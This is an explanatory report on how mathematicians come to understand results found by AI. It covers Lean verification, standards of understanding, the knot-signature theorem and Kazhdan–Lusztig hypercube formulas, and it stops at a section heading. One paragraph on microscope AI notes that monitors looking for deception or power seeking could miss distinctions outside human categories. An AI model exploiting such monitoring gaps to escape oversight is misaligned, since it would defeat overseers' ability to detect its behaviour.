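# AI-assisted mathematical discovery: when people come to understand what machines find

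## What does it mean to understand a result that a machine found?

AI-assisted mathematical discovery is the use of machine-learning systems to find new mathematics. These systems suggest conjectures, construct objects that mathematicians have sought, and prove theorems, including some that had been open for decades. In October 2026 the company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about proof-checking software, reports that around 45% of them came with code for checking some or all of the argument by computer. Such a check can establish that a theorem is true even if no person has followed the proof, but for some of the new results nobody can yet explain why they are true.

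### Knowing that and knowing why

The difference already appears in school arithmetic. The sums of the first few odd numbers are squares: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16. The sum of the first n odd numbers always seems to be n², and mathematical induction proves it. The formula holds for n = 1, since 1 = 1². If it holds for some number n, then adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so it also holds for n + 1. It therefore holds for every n. The philosopher William D'Alessandro, in *Explanation in Mathematics*, accepts the logic but finds little insight in it, because the algebra works without showing the reader what odd numbers have to do with squares.

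A second proof uses a picture. A single item is a square of side 1. Adding three more around it in an L-shape makes a square of side 2, adding five more makes a square of side 3, and so on. In the square below, each entry is the number of items in its layer, so there are one 1, three 3s, five 5s and seven 7s.

```
1 3 5 7
3 3 5 7
5 5 5 7
7 7 7 7
```

To grow from side n to side n + 1, a square needs n new items along one edge, n along an adjacent edge and one in the corner between them. That makes 2n + 1, the next odd number. Most people who see this feel they now know why adding consecutive odd numbers, starting from 1, always gives a square number.

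Philosophers disagree even about this case. Philip Kitcher and James Brown hold that inductive proofs typically do explain, in Brown's case because the step from n to n + 1 is what characterizes the natural numbers. Marc Lange argues that they never do. He notes that an induction can start at 5 instead of 1 and work both upwards and downwards. If both versions explained the result, the case n = 1 would help to explain the case n = 5 and vice versa, but explanations cannot be circular. Alan Baker replies that the version starting at 5 has two separate parts, so it may well explain less than the usual one. The two proofs above also share their central step, because the 2n + 1 in the algebra is exactly the number of items in the L-shaped border. A reader who sees the border in the formula can get the explanation from either proof, so whether a proof explains depends partly on the reader.

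Aristotle already drew this distinction, separating demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mathematical Explanation*, 2008). The near-exclusive reliance on rigorous proof is more recent. *Mathematical Illustration* (Harriss and Stange, 2026) dates it to the early twentieth century and describes how French engineering schools had until then taught geometry largely through the drawing of models. Mathematicians still put a good deal of effort into finding reasons for things they already believe, for example by publishing new proofs of old theorems. In 2015 a Polymath project, one of a series of open online collaborations, set out to explain why a certain infinite sum built from polynomials comes to zero, as calculations had already suggested. D'Alessandro reports that David Speyer's 2016 paper brought the project to a successful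 end.

### Formal proofs and neural networks

Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs in prose mixed with symbols and leave out steps that a trained reader can supply. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check it. People and AI systems can write formal proofs in software called a proof assistant, which checks them. Lean is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026). Lean's shared library, Mathlib, has over two million lines of curated code and covers most of undergraduate mathematics and a substantial part of what graduate students learn.

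Trust in Lean depends on its kernel, a small program that only checks proofs. Authors usually write proofs with commands called tactics, which generate the detailed steps that the kernel then accepts or rejects. According to Lean's reference manual, a bug in a tactic therefore does not endanger the system's soundness. Bugs in the kernel do, and there have been some. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents are very effective at finding such vulnerabilities, and links to two reports on kernel bugs from August 2026. Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels, so users can check a proof with several separate programs. Anthropic's model Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote a formal proof that one of these kernels is consistent relative to set theory.

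The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The Xena post gives the example of a statement that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is different from cⁿ. This looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes it false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no proof of it would pass. In more advanced subjects, reading the statement can take a lot of work. A proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous conjecture in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib. In about 38 of the roughly 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said it did. The Lean manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as malicious code. In its strictest procedure, a person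 writes the statement separately, and a tool rebuilds the proof in isolation and compares the two.

Formalizing a theorem can itself bring understanding, depending on who does it. Taylor, who uses AI to turn research papers into Lean, thinks that carefully formalizing a theorem by hand to Mathlib's standard gives perhaps the deepest understanding of it, because the person doing it has to find the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it. Taylor uses fully automatic formalization to find out quickly whether a theorem is correct.

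A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It works in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training runs the network on examples and changes the weights a little at a time to reduce its errors. The large language models that now write proofs are networks trained on text. Because nobody chose the weights by hand, a network may predict some quantity very accurately even though its makers have no formula for how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to find out how, mostly by looking for concepts in the lists of numbers that pass between layers. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. Some concepts correspond to a direction in the space of these lists, while weekdays and months are arranged in circles. There is no accepted theory of how a language model organizes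 meaning.

### How to tell whether people understand

The best-known standard for progress in mathematics comes from the geometer William Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Mathematicians succeed, he wrote, if their work "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". One of his examples was the four-colour theorem, which states that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's proof relied on a massive computer calculation and caused controversy. Thurston thought this had little to do with doubts about the theorem and that people wanted a proof they could understand.

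Harriss and Stange say readers often forget that Thurston's essay was part of a quarrel. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticized speculative mathematics and had cited Thurston's own work as a grand insight without a fully published proof. Their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”* objected that understanding comes on many levels, and that Thurston had described the level a teacher might want to instil in students. They have a point, because the standard doesn't specify whose understanding counts. For results from machines, it seems reasonable to begin with specialists in the field, since if they cannot explain a proof, probably no one can.

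Thurston's standard also gives no way of telling how far a particular result has come toward being understood. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026), which grew out of Terence Tao's lecture at that year's International Congress of Mathematicians, helps with this by dividing the solving of a problem into five stages. Tao derives the stages by asking what goes wrong if mathematicians aim only at the earlier ones. The first stage is finding a solution. If that is the only goal, wrong solutions pile up, so the second stage is verification. But a proof can be verified and still be understood by nobody, including the person who prompted the machine. An online database of problems posed by Paul Erdős already holds dozens of AI-generated submissions, including a substantial number that no expert has volunteered to vouch for. The third stage is therefore clear communication. The fourth is acceptance,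 which requires other mathematicians to digest the result and build it into their own work. In the fifth, the result enters the standard theory and the textbooks, and receives "its right proof rather than its first proof". Tao considers this last stage the slowest, the most valuable, and the one that AI can do least to speed up.

Results do not always pass through the stages in this order. Thurston recalls that experts came to believe Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Machine proofs are often checked before they are understood. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the AI proof one day after its release, before its new ideas had been explained.

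In this report, a result is verified once a computer check or an expert reading has shown that it is correct. It is understood, or translated, once people can explain why it holds and use its ideas elsewhere. An opaque result is verified but not understood, whether temporarily or permanently. Digestion is the work of explaining, simplifying and absorbing a proof after a person or machine has found it.

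Understanding is internal, and Thurston admitted that people are hardly aware of how their own understanding works. Its outward signs are easier to observe, and the most direct is a brief explanation of the key idea. Thurston estimated that within a subfield, one person can often explain the solution of a significant problem to another in minutes, though the same proof takes an hour as a talk and 15 or 20 pages as a paper. Tao similarly proposes that authors should not publish a result if they cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if it has been formally verified. It matters that a person gives the explanation and can answer questions about it. In Tao's experience, AI-written expositions have nearly flawless grammar but very often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the novel part.

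A simpler proof is another sign of understanding, since whoever finds one has usually seen which parts of the original were essential. A generalization is a similar sign, because it shows what the argument depends on. Reusing the method on another problem is also a sign. Thurston observed that a breakthrough usually represents a new way of thinking, and that such ways of thinking tend to apply in more than one situation. Reusing only the result is not enough, because people can apply a theorem without knowing why it is true. Number theorists, for example, derived consequences from the Riemann hypothesis for generations without a proof of it.

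None of these signs is conclusive. D'Alessandro notes that it is still debated how a proof's explanatory value relates to features like simplicity or generality. An AI system might simplify or generalize its own proof without helping people understand it. The signs also take time to appear. When Thurston put forward the geometrization conjecture, about the possible shapes of three-dimensional spaces, topologists needed a while just to see what it meant and what it was good for. If nobody has simplified a proof within a few weeks, that is only weak evidence that people don't understand it.

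### The forms in which results arrive

How much digestion a result needs depends a good deal on its form. A trained network gives people predictions. These may show that one quantity depends on another without showing how, and there is no theorem until someone has guessed the pattern, stated it precisely and proved it. In Tao's terms, such a result has not completed even the first stage. But anyone who gets from the network to a theorem will have had to understand much of the result along the way.

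A machine may also produce a construction, such as an arrangement of points that beats the previous record, or a short program that generates such an arrangement. A construction is often easy to check, because one can test directly whether it has the required property. A program has the advantage that people can read it, whereas a bare list of coordinates may be correct but give no hint of where it came from or whether a better one exists.

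A formal proof establishes that a result is correct, provided that the statement is the right one and the proof checker's kernel is sound, but the proof may be one that nobody would want to read. Thurston anticipated part of this difficulty when he observed that the derivative of a function can be thought of as a slope, a speed, the best linear approximation or what one sees under an ever stronger microscope, and that these differences start to disappear once someone translates them into precise formal definitions. Such ways of thinking make up much of a mathematician's understanding but are easily lost in the formal text, so people may have to reconstruct them.

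A prose proof, by contrast, looks like something at Tao's third stage, readable and addressed to people, even though nobody may have verified it yet. OpenAI retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. Tao also points out that human authors leave signs of difficulty, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, which readers can use to judge where to slow down. A smoothly written machine proof may make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

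Many results come in more than one form, most often as a prose paper with Lean code, and the two need not match. An OpenAI paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, claims to prove the full conjecture, but the main theorem in the code is a corollary from the paper.

### Shared concepts or separate ones

There are two broad views on whether people should expect to understand what machines find. Convergent realism holds that capable inquirers who study the same subject arrive at the same concepts, or at concepts they can translate into one another. Incommensurability is the view that the concepts of two bodies of knowledge may not be fully translatable into one another. The word comes from geometry, where the side and the diagonal of a square are incommensurable because no unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both. Thomas Kuhn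 and Paul Feyerabend applied the word to scientific theories in the 1960s.

The two views lead to different expectations about machine results. If convergent realism is right, the features that a network relies on should be quantities mathematicians already know, or new ones that they can define and adopt. Specialists should be able to extract and retell a line of argument from even an enormously long formal proof. Systems that worked independently should arrive at the same ideas as one another and as people, and opaque results should become clear with sustained study. Incommensurability predicts that some results will stay opaque. Some theorems would still have no short account after people had verified and studied them for years, and some networks would have useful features that nobody could define. Partial translations might still exist, but each would leave out something that the proof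 needs. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, consider it possible that mathematics will divide into a part that humans can understand and a part that they cannot. They suggest that AI-generated proofs are harder to compress than long human ones, but offer no measurements.

Pierucci and colleagues separate ideas that people were unlikely to think of, but can grasp once they see them, from distinctions for which humans have no adequate concept. The first kind is easy to mistake for incommensurability. A bizarre-looking proof that specialists follow after a month of work belongs to this kind and, if anything, supports convergent realism. Agreement between machines does not settle the question, since two networks could converge on the same distinction and people might still be unable to say what it is. The main practical difficulty is that both views are compatible with nobody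 understanding a result in the first months after it appears.

This question also matters to AI safety researchers, some of whom have proposed training a powerful model and then studying it instead of letting it act, an approach called microscope AI. People would extract what the model has learned about the world and use it themselves, which is meant to avoid the risks of a system that pursues its own goals. The plan works only if people can understand what they find inside the model. Mathematics is a fairly good place to test it, because people can independently check whether what the model has learned is correct. Monitoring AI systems has a similar weakness. Pierucci and colleagues point out that monitors look for categories that humans can specify, such as deception or power seeking, so they could miss a distinction that affects a model's behaviour but doesn't match any such category.

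## What did mathematicians learn from a neural network trained on knots?

In 2021 machine-learning researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked with mathematicians from Oxford and Sydney to see whether neural networks could help find new theorems. *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* (Davies, Veličković and colleagues, 2021) reported one result about knots and another in representation theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. The work on knots began with a network's predictions, which explain nothing on their own, and led to a theorem that people formulated and proved. The steps in between are on record, so we can tell fairly exactly which part of the discovery came from the machine.

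### Two ways to measure a knot

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Two knots count as the same if one can be pulled into the shape of the other without cutting the loop or passing it through itself. To tell knots apart, topologists compute invariants, which are quantities that this kind of pulling doesn't change.

One of these is the signature, written σ, which comes from algebra. Take a two-sided surface that has the knot as its edge, choose a basic set of loops on the surface, and record in a symmetric table how these loops link with one another. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues of the table minus the number of negative ones, and for a knot it is always even. The figure-eight knot, the simplest knot after the trefoil, has this table:

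```
 2  -1
-1  -2
```

Its eigenvalues are √5 and −√5, one positive and one negative, so the signature is 0. *Computations of the slice genus and the unknotting number of links* (2026) describes the signature as classical and quick to compute.

The other kind of invariant comes from geometry. For most knots, the space around the knot has a hyperbolic geometry, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. Each such space has only one complete geometry of this kind, so volumes and lengths measured in it are also invariants of the knot. The space extends infinitely far towards the knot, but its total volume is finite. This infinite end is called the cusp, and its cross-section is a flat torus, the surface formed by joining the opposite sides of a parallelogram.

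The meridian is a loop on this torus that goes once around the strand of the knot, and the longitude is a loop that runs once along the knot's whole length. On the unrolled torus, each loop becomes a straight arrow in the plane. Each arrow can be written as a complex number, with μ for the meridian and λ for the longitude. *Hyperbolic Invariants*, from the online knot table KnotInfo, rotates the plane so that the longitude's arrow is horizontal. This makes λ real, leaving three real numbers: λ and the real and imaginary parts of μ.

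The theorem linking these three numbers to the signature surprised some topologists, according to *Rigor with Machine Learning from Field Theory to the Poincaré Conjecture* (2024), because the two kinds of invariant seem so different.

### From millions of knots to three numbers

The general method of Davies and colleagues begins with a hunch that two sets of quantities are related. They illustrate it with solids like the cube. Suppose nobody knew Euler's formula, that the number of faces equals edges minus vertices plus 2 (for a cube, 12 − 8 + 2 = 6). Mathematicians could train a model on many solids to predict the number of faces from the numbers of vertices and edges, the volume and the surface area, then test it on solids it had not seen. If it did better than chance, the quantities would probably be related. The mathematicians could then check which inputs the predictions depended on,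 and would find that volume and surface area did not matter. They would guess a formula from the remaining inputs, test it, and try again if it failed. If the model did no better than chance, there could still be a relationship too complicated for it to learn.

The team suspected that a knot's hyperbolic invariants would predict its algebraic ones. They chose the signature as the target because it is a whole number, is well understood and is easy to compute for large knots. They used SnapPy, a program for studying three-dimensional spaces, to assemble about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and about a million random knots from diagrams with 80 crossings. They then trained an ordinary neural network, with three inner layers of 300 units each, to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants.

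On random knots outside its training data, the network predicted the signature correctly 78% of the time, compared with a baseline of 25%. Its wrong predictions were all off by 2, the smallest possible error because a knot's signature is always even.

Saliency then showed which inputs mattered. The idea is to nudge one input at a time and see how much the network's error changes. Davies and colleagues averaged the size of this effect over all the knots in a dataset:

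rᵢ = (1/N) Σ |∂L/∂xᵢ|

Here N is the number of knots, xᵢ is the i-th input, and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A large rᵢ means that the predictions are sensitive to xᵢ. The three cusp numbers (λ and the two parts of μ) had the largest values, and a new network given only these three predicted the signature as well as the first one had.

Saliency doesn't show how the inputs combine, and it is not always reliable. Geordie Williamson, the representation theorist among the co-authors, writes in *Is deep learning a useful tool for the pure mathematician?* (2023) that this simple gradient method is apparently very brittle in real-world applications. The follow-up network provided a check in this case, because it would have done worse if saliency had missed something important.

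### The natural slope

The mathematicians now had three numbers and no formula. They thought about what the numbers meant on the torus and came up with a new invariant, the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ)

Re stands for the real part, so if μ = a + bi, the formula gives λa/(a² + b²). Geometrically, a person who leaves the meridian at right angles and walks straight across the flat torus eventually returns to the meridian, having gone once along the longitude minus some number of turns around the meridian. That number, which need not be whole, is the natural slope.

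When the team plotted the signature against the natural slope, the points lay close to a straight line, with the signature about half the slope. A linear model using only the slope reached 78% accuracy, the same as the original network. Judging by accuracy alone, the slope therefore captured everything the network had learned from the geometry, and nobody had to work out what the network's weights were computing.

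For the figure-eight knot, λ is 2√3, or about 3.46, and μ is i, so the two arrows are at right angles. Dividing λ by μ gives −2√3i, whose real part is 0. The walk that leaves the meridian at right angles runs along the longitude and comes back to where it began. The signature is also 0, as in the table above. Both quantities are 0 because reflecting a knot in a mirror reverses their signs, and the figure-eight knot is the same as its mirror image.

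For a chiral knot, one that differs from its mirror image, neither quantity has to be zero. The signs need care because a table that lists the mirror image would reverse both, and according to KnotInfo, orientation issues in its data are still being checked.

### A conjecture, its counterexamples and a theorem

The first conjecture was that twice the signature and the slope never differ by much more than the volume allows. For some constants c₁ and c₂, every hyperbolic knot K would satisfy

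|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Several large datasets supported this, but the mathematicians suspected that special knots might violate it. To look for exceptions, they generated about 36,000 closed braids, which are knots made by joining the ends of intertwined strands. Most were heavily twisted, and some turned out to be counterexamples. Random knots had not revealed the problem because such braids are atypical.

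The inequality fails for some highly twisted knots. When three neighbouring strands that run in the same direction are twisted together, each full turn changes the slope by about 9, the square of the number of strands, but changes twice the signature by only about 8. After a hundred turns, the gap between the two has grown by about 100. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many turns are added, so no choice of c₁ and c₂ makes the inequality hold for all these knots. This problem arises only when the number of strands is odd. With two strands, for example, both quantities change by about 4 per turn.

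Twisting does leave a trace elsewhere in the geometry. A loop around the twisted strands becomes very short, and with it the injectivity radius, which is roughly half the length of the shortest closed path in the space once one leaves the cusp aside. This was among the next most salient inputs in the network's ranking. The corrected statement, which the mathematicians proved, includes it: there is a constant c such that, for every hyperbolic knot K,

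|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) · inj(K)⁻³

When the injectivity radius shrinks, the right-hand side grows, so the inequality allows a larger gap. In practice the radius tends not to get very small, even for knots of large volume. The data show that c must be at least 0.23392, and Davies and colleagues think it reasonable to conjecture that c is at most 0.3.

The proof explains where the factor 2 comes from. It uses surfaces that have the knot as their edge, including one-sided surfaces like a Möbius band. The edge of such a surface traces a curve on the torus, and this curve has a slope. A formula that Cameron Gordon and Richard Litherland published in 1978 implies that twice the signature differs from that slope by at most twice the number of independent loops on the surface. The proof therefore only needs a fairly simple surface whose edge closely follows the natural slope. The volume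 divided by the cube of the injectivity radius indicates how many small balls it takes to fill the space, and this limits how complicated the surface has to be. One topologist could explain this outline to another in a few minutes, which Thurston considered a mark of understanding.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), a companion paper by Davies, the mathematicians András Juhász and Marc Lackenby, and Nenad Tomašev, gives the full proof. It also contains a refined inequality that does not use the injectivity radius. This inequality corrects the slope for each short closed path that links the knot an odd number of times, and then needs only a bound proportional to the volume. Twisting an odd number of strands creates these paths, so the mathematicians had learned from the counterexamples what to correct. The journal version, by Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2024),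 appeared in *Geometry & Topology*.

### Would ordinary statistics have been enough?

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published the critique *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021) within days of the *Nature* paper. He divides the knot project into eleven steps and finds machine learning in only two. It was used to discover that the signature could be predicted and to reduce the inputs to three. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, suspected that counterexamples existed, repaired the conjecture and proved it. Specialized software without AI computed the invariants, and Davis thinks this software was almost certainly more sophisticated than the network.

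Davis mainly objects that the problem did not suit deep learning. Neural networks do best with images or text, where each example has a huge number of low-level inputs and no small subset of them determines the answer. The knot problem had nearly three million examples, a simple formula and only twelve inputs, three of which mattered. Davis sees no reason to use a network with 200,000 parameters (adjustable numbers) when conventional statistics would probably have found the same thing. Two years later, Williamson himself published a rule of thumb consistent with this objection, that deep learning is worth considering when a problem is difficult because it has many dimensions.

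Davis also objects to the phrase "guiding human intuition". For Davis, having an intuition for a result means feeling why it makes sense, and a network that can predict something 78% of the time, mostly from three features, does not provide that. It can, however, mark some conjectures as worth pursuing and others as probably false. The two sides are closer on this point than they seem, since Davies and colleagues describe their method as a "test bed for intuition", a quick way to find out whether a hunch deserves more work. They differ partly over the word, because Williamson counts spotting patterns as part of intuition, while Davis uses it only for the later sense of why a result is true.

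Davis admits to knowing very little about knot theory and does not judge the theorem's importance. But Davis adds that everyone involved, including the mathematicians, had an incentive to play up the AI because it was the reason for the publicity.

People can test the claim about statistics, and some have done so unintentionally. *KAN* (2024) introduced a type of network with adjustable curves on its connections and tried it on the knot data. One very small version combines 17 inputs into a single number and uses it to predict the signature, which is close to what statisticians call an additive model. According to a note in the same paper, a laboratory at Georgia Tech then reached 80% accuracy with an ordinary network of only 60 parameters.

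| Predictor of the signature | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original network (Davies and colleagues) | about 200,000 | 78.0% |
| Small network in *KAN*, 17 inputs | about 200 | 81.6% |
| Ordinary network from Georgia Tech | 60 | 80% |
| Real part of μ alone | not given | 65.0% |
| Imaginary part of μ alone | not given | 43.8% |
| Natural slope | not given | 83.1% |

The slope scores 83.1% here and 78% in the *Nature* paper, so differences of a few points between the two studies mean little. But the difference between 200,000 parameters and 60 supports Davis, as does the 65% that the real part of μ scores on its own. The researchers didn't need saliency either. The philosopher Duede (2022) points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* that they could have searched through combinations of inputs instead. There are only 220 ways to choose three inputs out of twelve,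 few enough to try them all with a small model.

Davis was very probably right on the narrow question. It is harder to say whether anyone would have found the relationship without the project. The people who later succeeded with tiny models already knew that there was a pattern and which quantity to predict. Topologists had the invariants and the software before 2021, and Davies and colleagues express surprise that such a simple connection had gone unnoticed in such a well-studied field. Probably no one had decided to compare these particular invariants across millions of knots, and the prospect of using a neural network seems to have prompted that decision.

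None of this affects the theorem. Duede distinguishes between discovering a claim and justifying it, and places the network's role entirely in discovery. The proof would be just as good if the conjecture had come to someone in a dream. Davis's point does matter, however, for whether people can understand what machines find. The network had picked up a relationship simple enough for a 60-parameter model, which is a good part of why mathematicians could restate it in one line. That makes this an easy case, and it provides little evidence about whether people could understand networks whose predictions depend on thousands of inputs at once.

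### What the slope has been good for

The discoverers themselves found two uses for the theorem. One concerns Dehn surgery, in which topologists remove a tube around the knot and glue it back differently to make a new space. A fraction p/q describes the gluing. The curve that goes p times around the meridian and q times along the longitude bounds a disk in the reglued tube. Most choices of p/q give another hyperbolic space, and those that do not are called exceptional. Ian Agol and Marc Lackenby independently proved in 2000 that a surgery can be exceptional only if its curve on the torus has length at most 6.

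For the figure-eight knot, the meridian has length 1 and the longitude, at right angles to it, has length √12, so a curve with p meridians and one longitude has length √(p² + 12). That is about 5.3 for p = 4 and about 6.1 for p = 5. Only the whole numbers from −4 to 4 remain, and Ichihara and Mattman (2023), in *Boundary slopes (nearly) bound exceptional slopes*, list exactly these as exceptional. They are centred on 0, the knot's natural slope. In general, short curves run nearly at right angles to the meridian, so the exceptional fractions lie near the natural slope with its sign reversed. If the error term is small, the new theorem implies that they also lie fairly near −2σ. The (−2,3,7) pretzel knot has signature −8, so −2σ is 16, and its exceptional fractions run from 16 to 20.

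The other use concerns surfaces in four dimensions. Kunio Murasugi showed in 1965 that a knot with a large signature cannot be the edge of a simple surface in four-dimensional space. Because the theorem links the natural slope to the signature, the slope also gives information about these surfaces, even though it is defined entirely by three-dimensional geometry.

Machine-learning researchers outside the original team have used the slope as a test case. *Singularity Formation* (2026) retells the experiments with small networks, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) teaches the project step by step as a model for turning a vague idea into a machine-learning problem. These works reuse the example more than the mathematics, and they are much weaker evidence of understanding than new theorems about the slope by other topologists would be.

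The most informative of these tests is in *KAN*, which tried to have the machine write down the formula itself. With no target quantity specified, the networks rediscovered the link with the signature and two other relations, all three already known. With the signature as the target, the most accurate formula scored 84.0%, slightly above the natural slope, and its values almost coincided with the slope's. But it was made of nested exponentials, sines and tangents. The system produced something resembling λa/(a² + b²) only when the researchers had it look for a quotient of two polynomials, and even that had stray coefficients such as 4.76 and 3.09 where the human formula has none. The machine had found nearly the same function as the mathematicians, but nothing in its formula points to the walk across the torus.

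## Were the patterns found in representation theory and elliptic curves explained?

The knot network had about a dozen inputs, and three of them were enough. The other network in the *Nature* paper had to process entire graphs, often far too large for a person to take in, so Davis's objection that the problem did not need deep learning is weaker here. With this network's help, the mathematicians proved a theorem, though a weaker one than they wanted. In 2022 a different group noticed a wave-like pattern in data about elliptic curves, after programs trained on such data had predicted a property of the curves better than expected. Number theorists explained a closely related pattern about eighteen months later, but the original pattern still has no proof.

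### Permutations, intervals and polynomials

A permutation is an ordering of a set of items, and the symmetric group S₃ consists of the six orderings of 0, 1 and 2. An inversion is a pair of numbers in which the larger comes first. The ordering 120 has two inversions, because 1 and 2 both come before 0. The Bruhat graph has an edge between two orderings whenever swapping two numbers turns one into the other, and the edge points towards the ordering with fewer inversions. For S₃ the orderings fall into four rows:

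```
      210         3 inversions
   120   201      2 inversions
   021   102      1 inversion
      012         0 inversions
```

Each ordering has an edge to every ordering in the rows directly above and below it. Another edge runs from 210 to 012 because they differ by a swap of 0 and 2. If a downward path leads from y to x, the interval [x, y] is the part of the graph that such paths pass through.

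In 1979 David Kazhdan and George Lusztig assigned a polynomial in a variable q to each such pair x and y. In several important cases these Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials govern the irreducible representations, the building blocks of representation theory. The usual way to compute them starts from the ordering with no inversions and works outwards, and each step may need any of the polynomials found before it. A computer can produce billions of polynomials this way, but the procedure does little to explain why a particular pair has the polynomial it does.

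In S₃ the polynomials all equal 1. A polynomial equals 1 exactly when every ordering in the interval has the same number of edges to others in the interval, and in the full graph above that number is three. The first exceptions come in S₄, the orderings of 0, 1, 2 and 3. *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (Blundell, Buesing and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the interval between 0213 and 2301. Eight orderings lie between these two, and they form a ring. The bottom ordering has edges to every second member of the ring, and the top one has edges to the other four. The top and bottom therefore have four edges each while the rest have three, and the polynomial is 1 + q. The interval between 1032 and 3120 has the same shape and the same polynomial.

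Lusztig and Matthew Dyer independently conjectured in the 1980s that intervals of the same shape always have the same polynomial. If this combinatorial invariance conjecture is true, the graph determines the polynomial even without its labels. In the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *An interview with Christian Gaetz*, Gaetz, a Berkeley mathematician who works on the conjecture, finds it surprising that an unlabeled graph could determine so much geometric information.

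### From salient edges to hypercubes

Davies and colleagues trained a graph neural network to predict the coefficients of the polynomial from the unlabelled interval. This kind of network attaches a list of numbers to each point of a graph and updates each list several times using the lists of neighbouring points, so that information spreads along the edges. It then combines the lists into a prediction. The network did reasonably well. The researchers tried various ways of presenting the graph, and the predictions became much more accurate when they used a smaller graph suggested by earlier research. The accuracy made it plausible that a rule existed but didn't show what the rule was.

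They then worked out which parts of each graph mattered most to the predictions, and grouped the edges in those parts by the swap each represents. Swaps involving the smallest or the largest number were more common there than in the intervals as a whole, and swaps of consecutive numbers were less common. The pattern held across ten retrainings. This was surprising because the network was never given the swaps, and nobody can recover them from the unlabelled graph.

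The salient edges led the mathematicians to ask what happens if 0 stays in the place it has in x. The orderings in [x, y] that keep it there form a smaller interval. Since 0 never moves, this interval can be treated as one of orderings of one number fewer. The edges that leave it are the ones that move 0, and these were among the salient edges. Blundell, Geordie Williamson and colleagues give this as their original reason for looking at the smaller interval. Two of the edges leaving it typically span a square, three span a cube, and larger numbers span a higher-dimensional cube, or hypercube.

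The interval between 0213 and 2301 shows the split. Four of its orderings begin with 0, namely 0213, 0231, 0312 and 0321, and they form a square. Two edges lead from 0213 to orderings in which 0 has moved, 1203 and 2013, and 2103 completes a second square. The formula that Blundell and colleagues found adds a contribution from each part:

∂P = inductive piece + hypercube piece

Here ∂P is a disguised version of the Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomial P. If y has ℓ more inversions than x, then

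∂P(q) = (P(q) − q^ℓ P(1/q)) / (1 − q)

In the example, ℓ is 3. The inductive piece comes from the smaller interval, a square whose polynomial is 1, and equals (1 − q²)/(1 − q) = 1 + q. For the hypercube piece, each of the two edges that move 0 contributes 1 and the far corner of their square contributes q − 1, for a sum of q + 1. The formula replaces q by 1/q in this sum and multiplies by q², giving q + q². The two pieces add up to 1 + 2q + q². Multiplying by 1 − q gives 1 + q − q² − q³. Because P can have degree at most 1, it must be 1 + q, which is the correct polynomial.

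Blundell and colleagues proved that this formula holds for every interval in every symmetric group, provided the smaller piece consists of the orderings that keep 0 in place. The proof relies on the geometry of Schubert varieties, spaces whose singularities the polynomials describe. Unlike the usual computation, the formula uses no polynomials from outside the interval. The formula does not settle the conjecture, because applying it requires knowing where 0 is, and the conjecture is about graphs without labels.

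They therefore defined a hypercube decomposition using only the shape of the graph. It consists of a chosen point in the interval and everything below it, subject to two conditions. If this part contains two adjoining edges of a four-point diamond, it must contain the whole diamond. The edges that enter it from outside must also fit together into hypercubes. An interval can have many such decompositions, and Blundell and colleagues conjectured that the formula gives the right polynomial for all of them. Since every interval has at least one, a proof of the conjecture would establish combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups and provide a way to calculate the polynomial from the unlabelled graph.

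The evidence for this stronger statement came from computer checks. The team tested all the roughly three million intervals in the groups up to S₇ and a sample from S₈ and S₉, and found no exception. The sample contained more than 130,000 intervals of different shapes according to the *Nature* paper, and over a million according to Blundell and colleagues. Blundell and colleagues also found that the idea does not extend to every group covered by the invariance conjecture, because one interval in the symmetry group of the icosahedron has no hypercube decomposition.

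It is unclear whether the network used anything like this formula or computed something quite different, because saliency shows only that its predictions were sensitive to certain edges. The mathematicians used the saliency results as a hint and then found their own rule.

### What became of the conjecture

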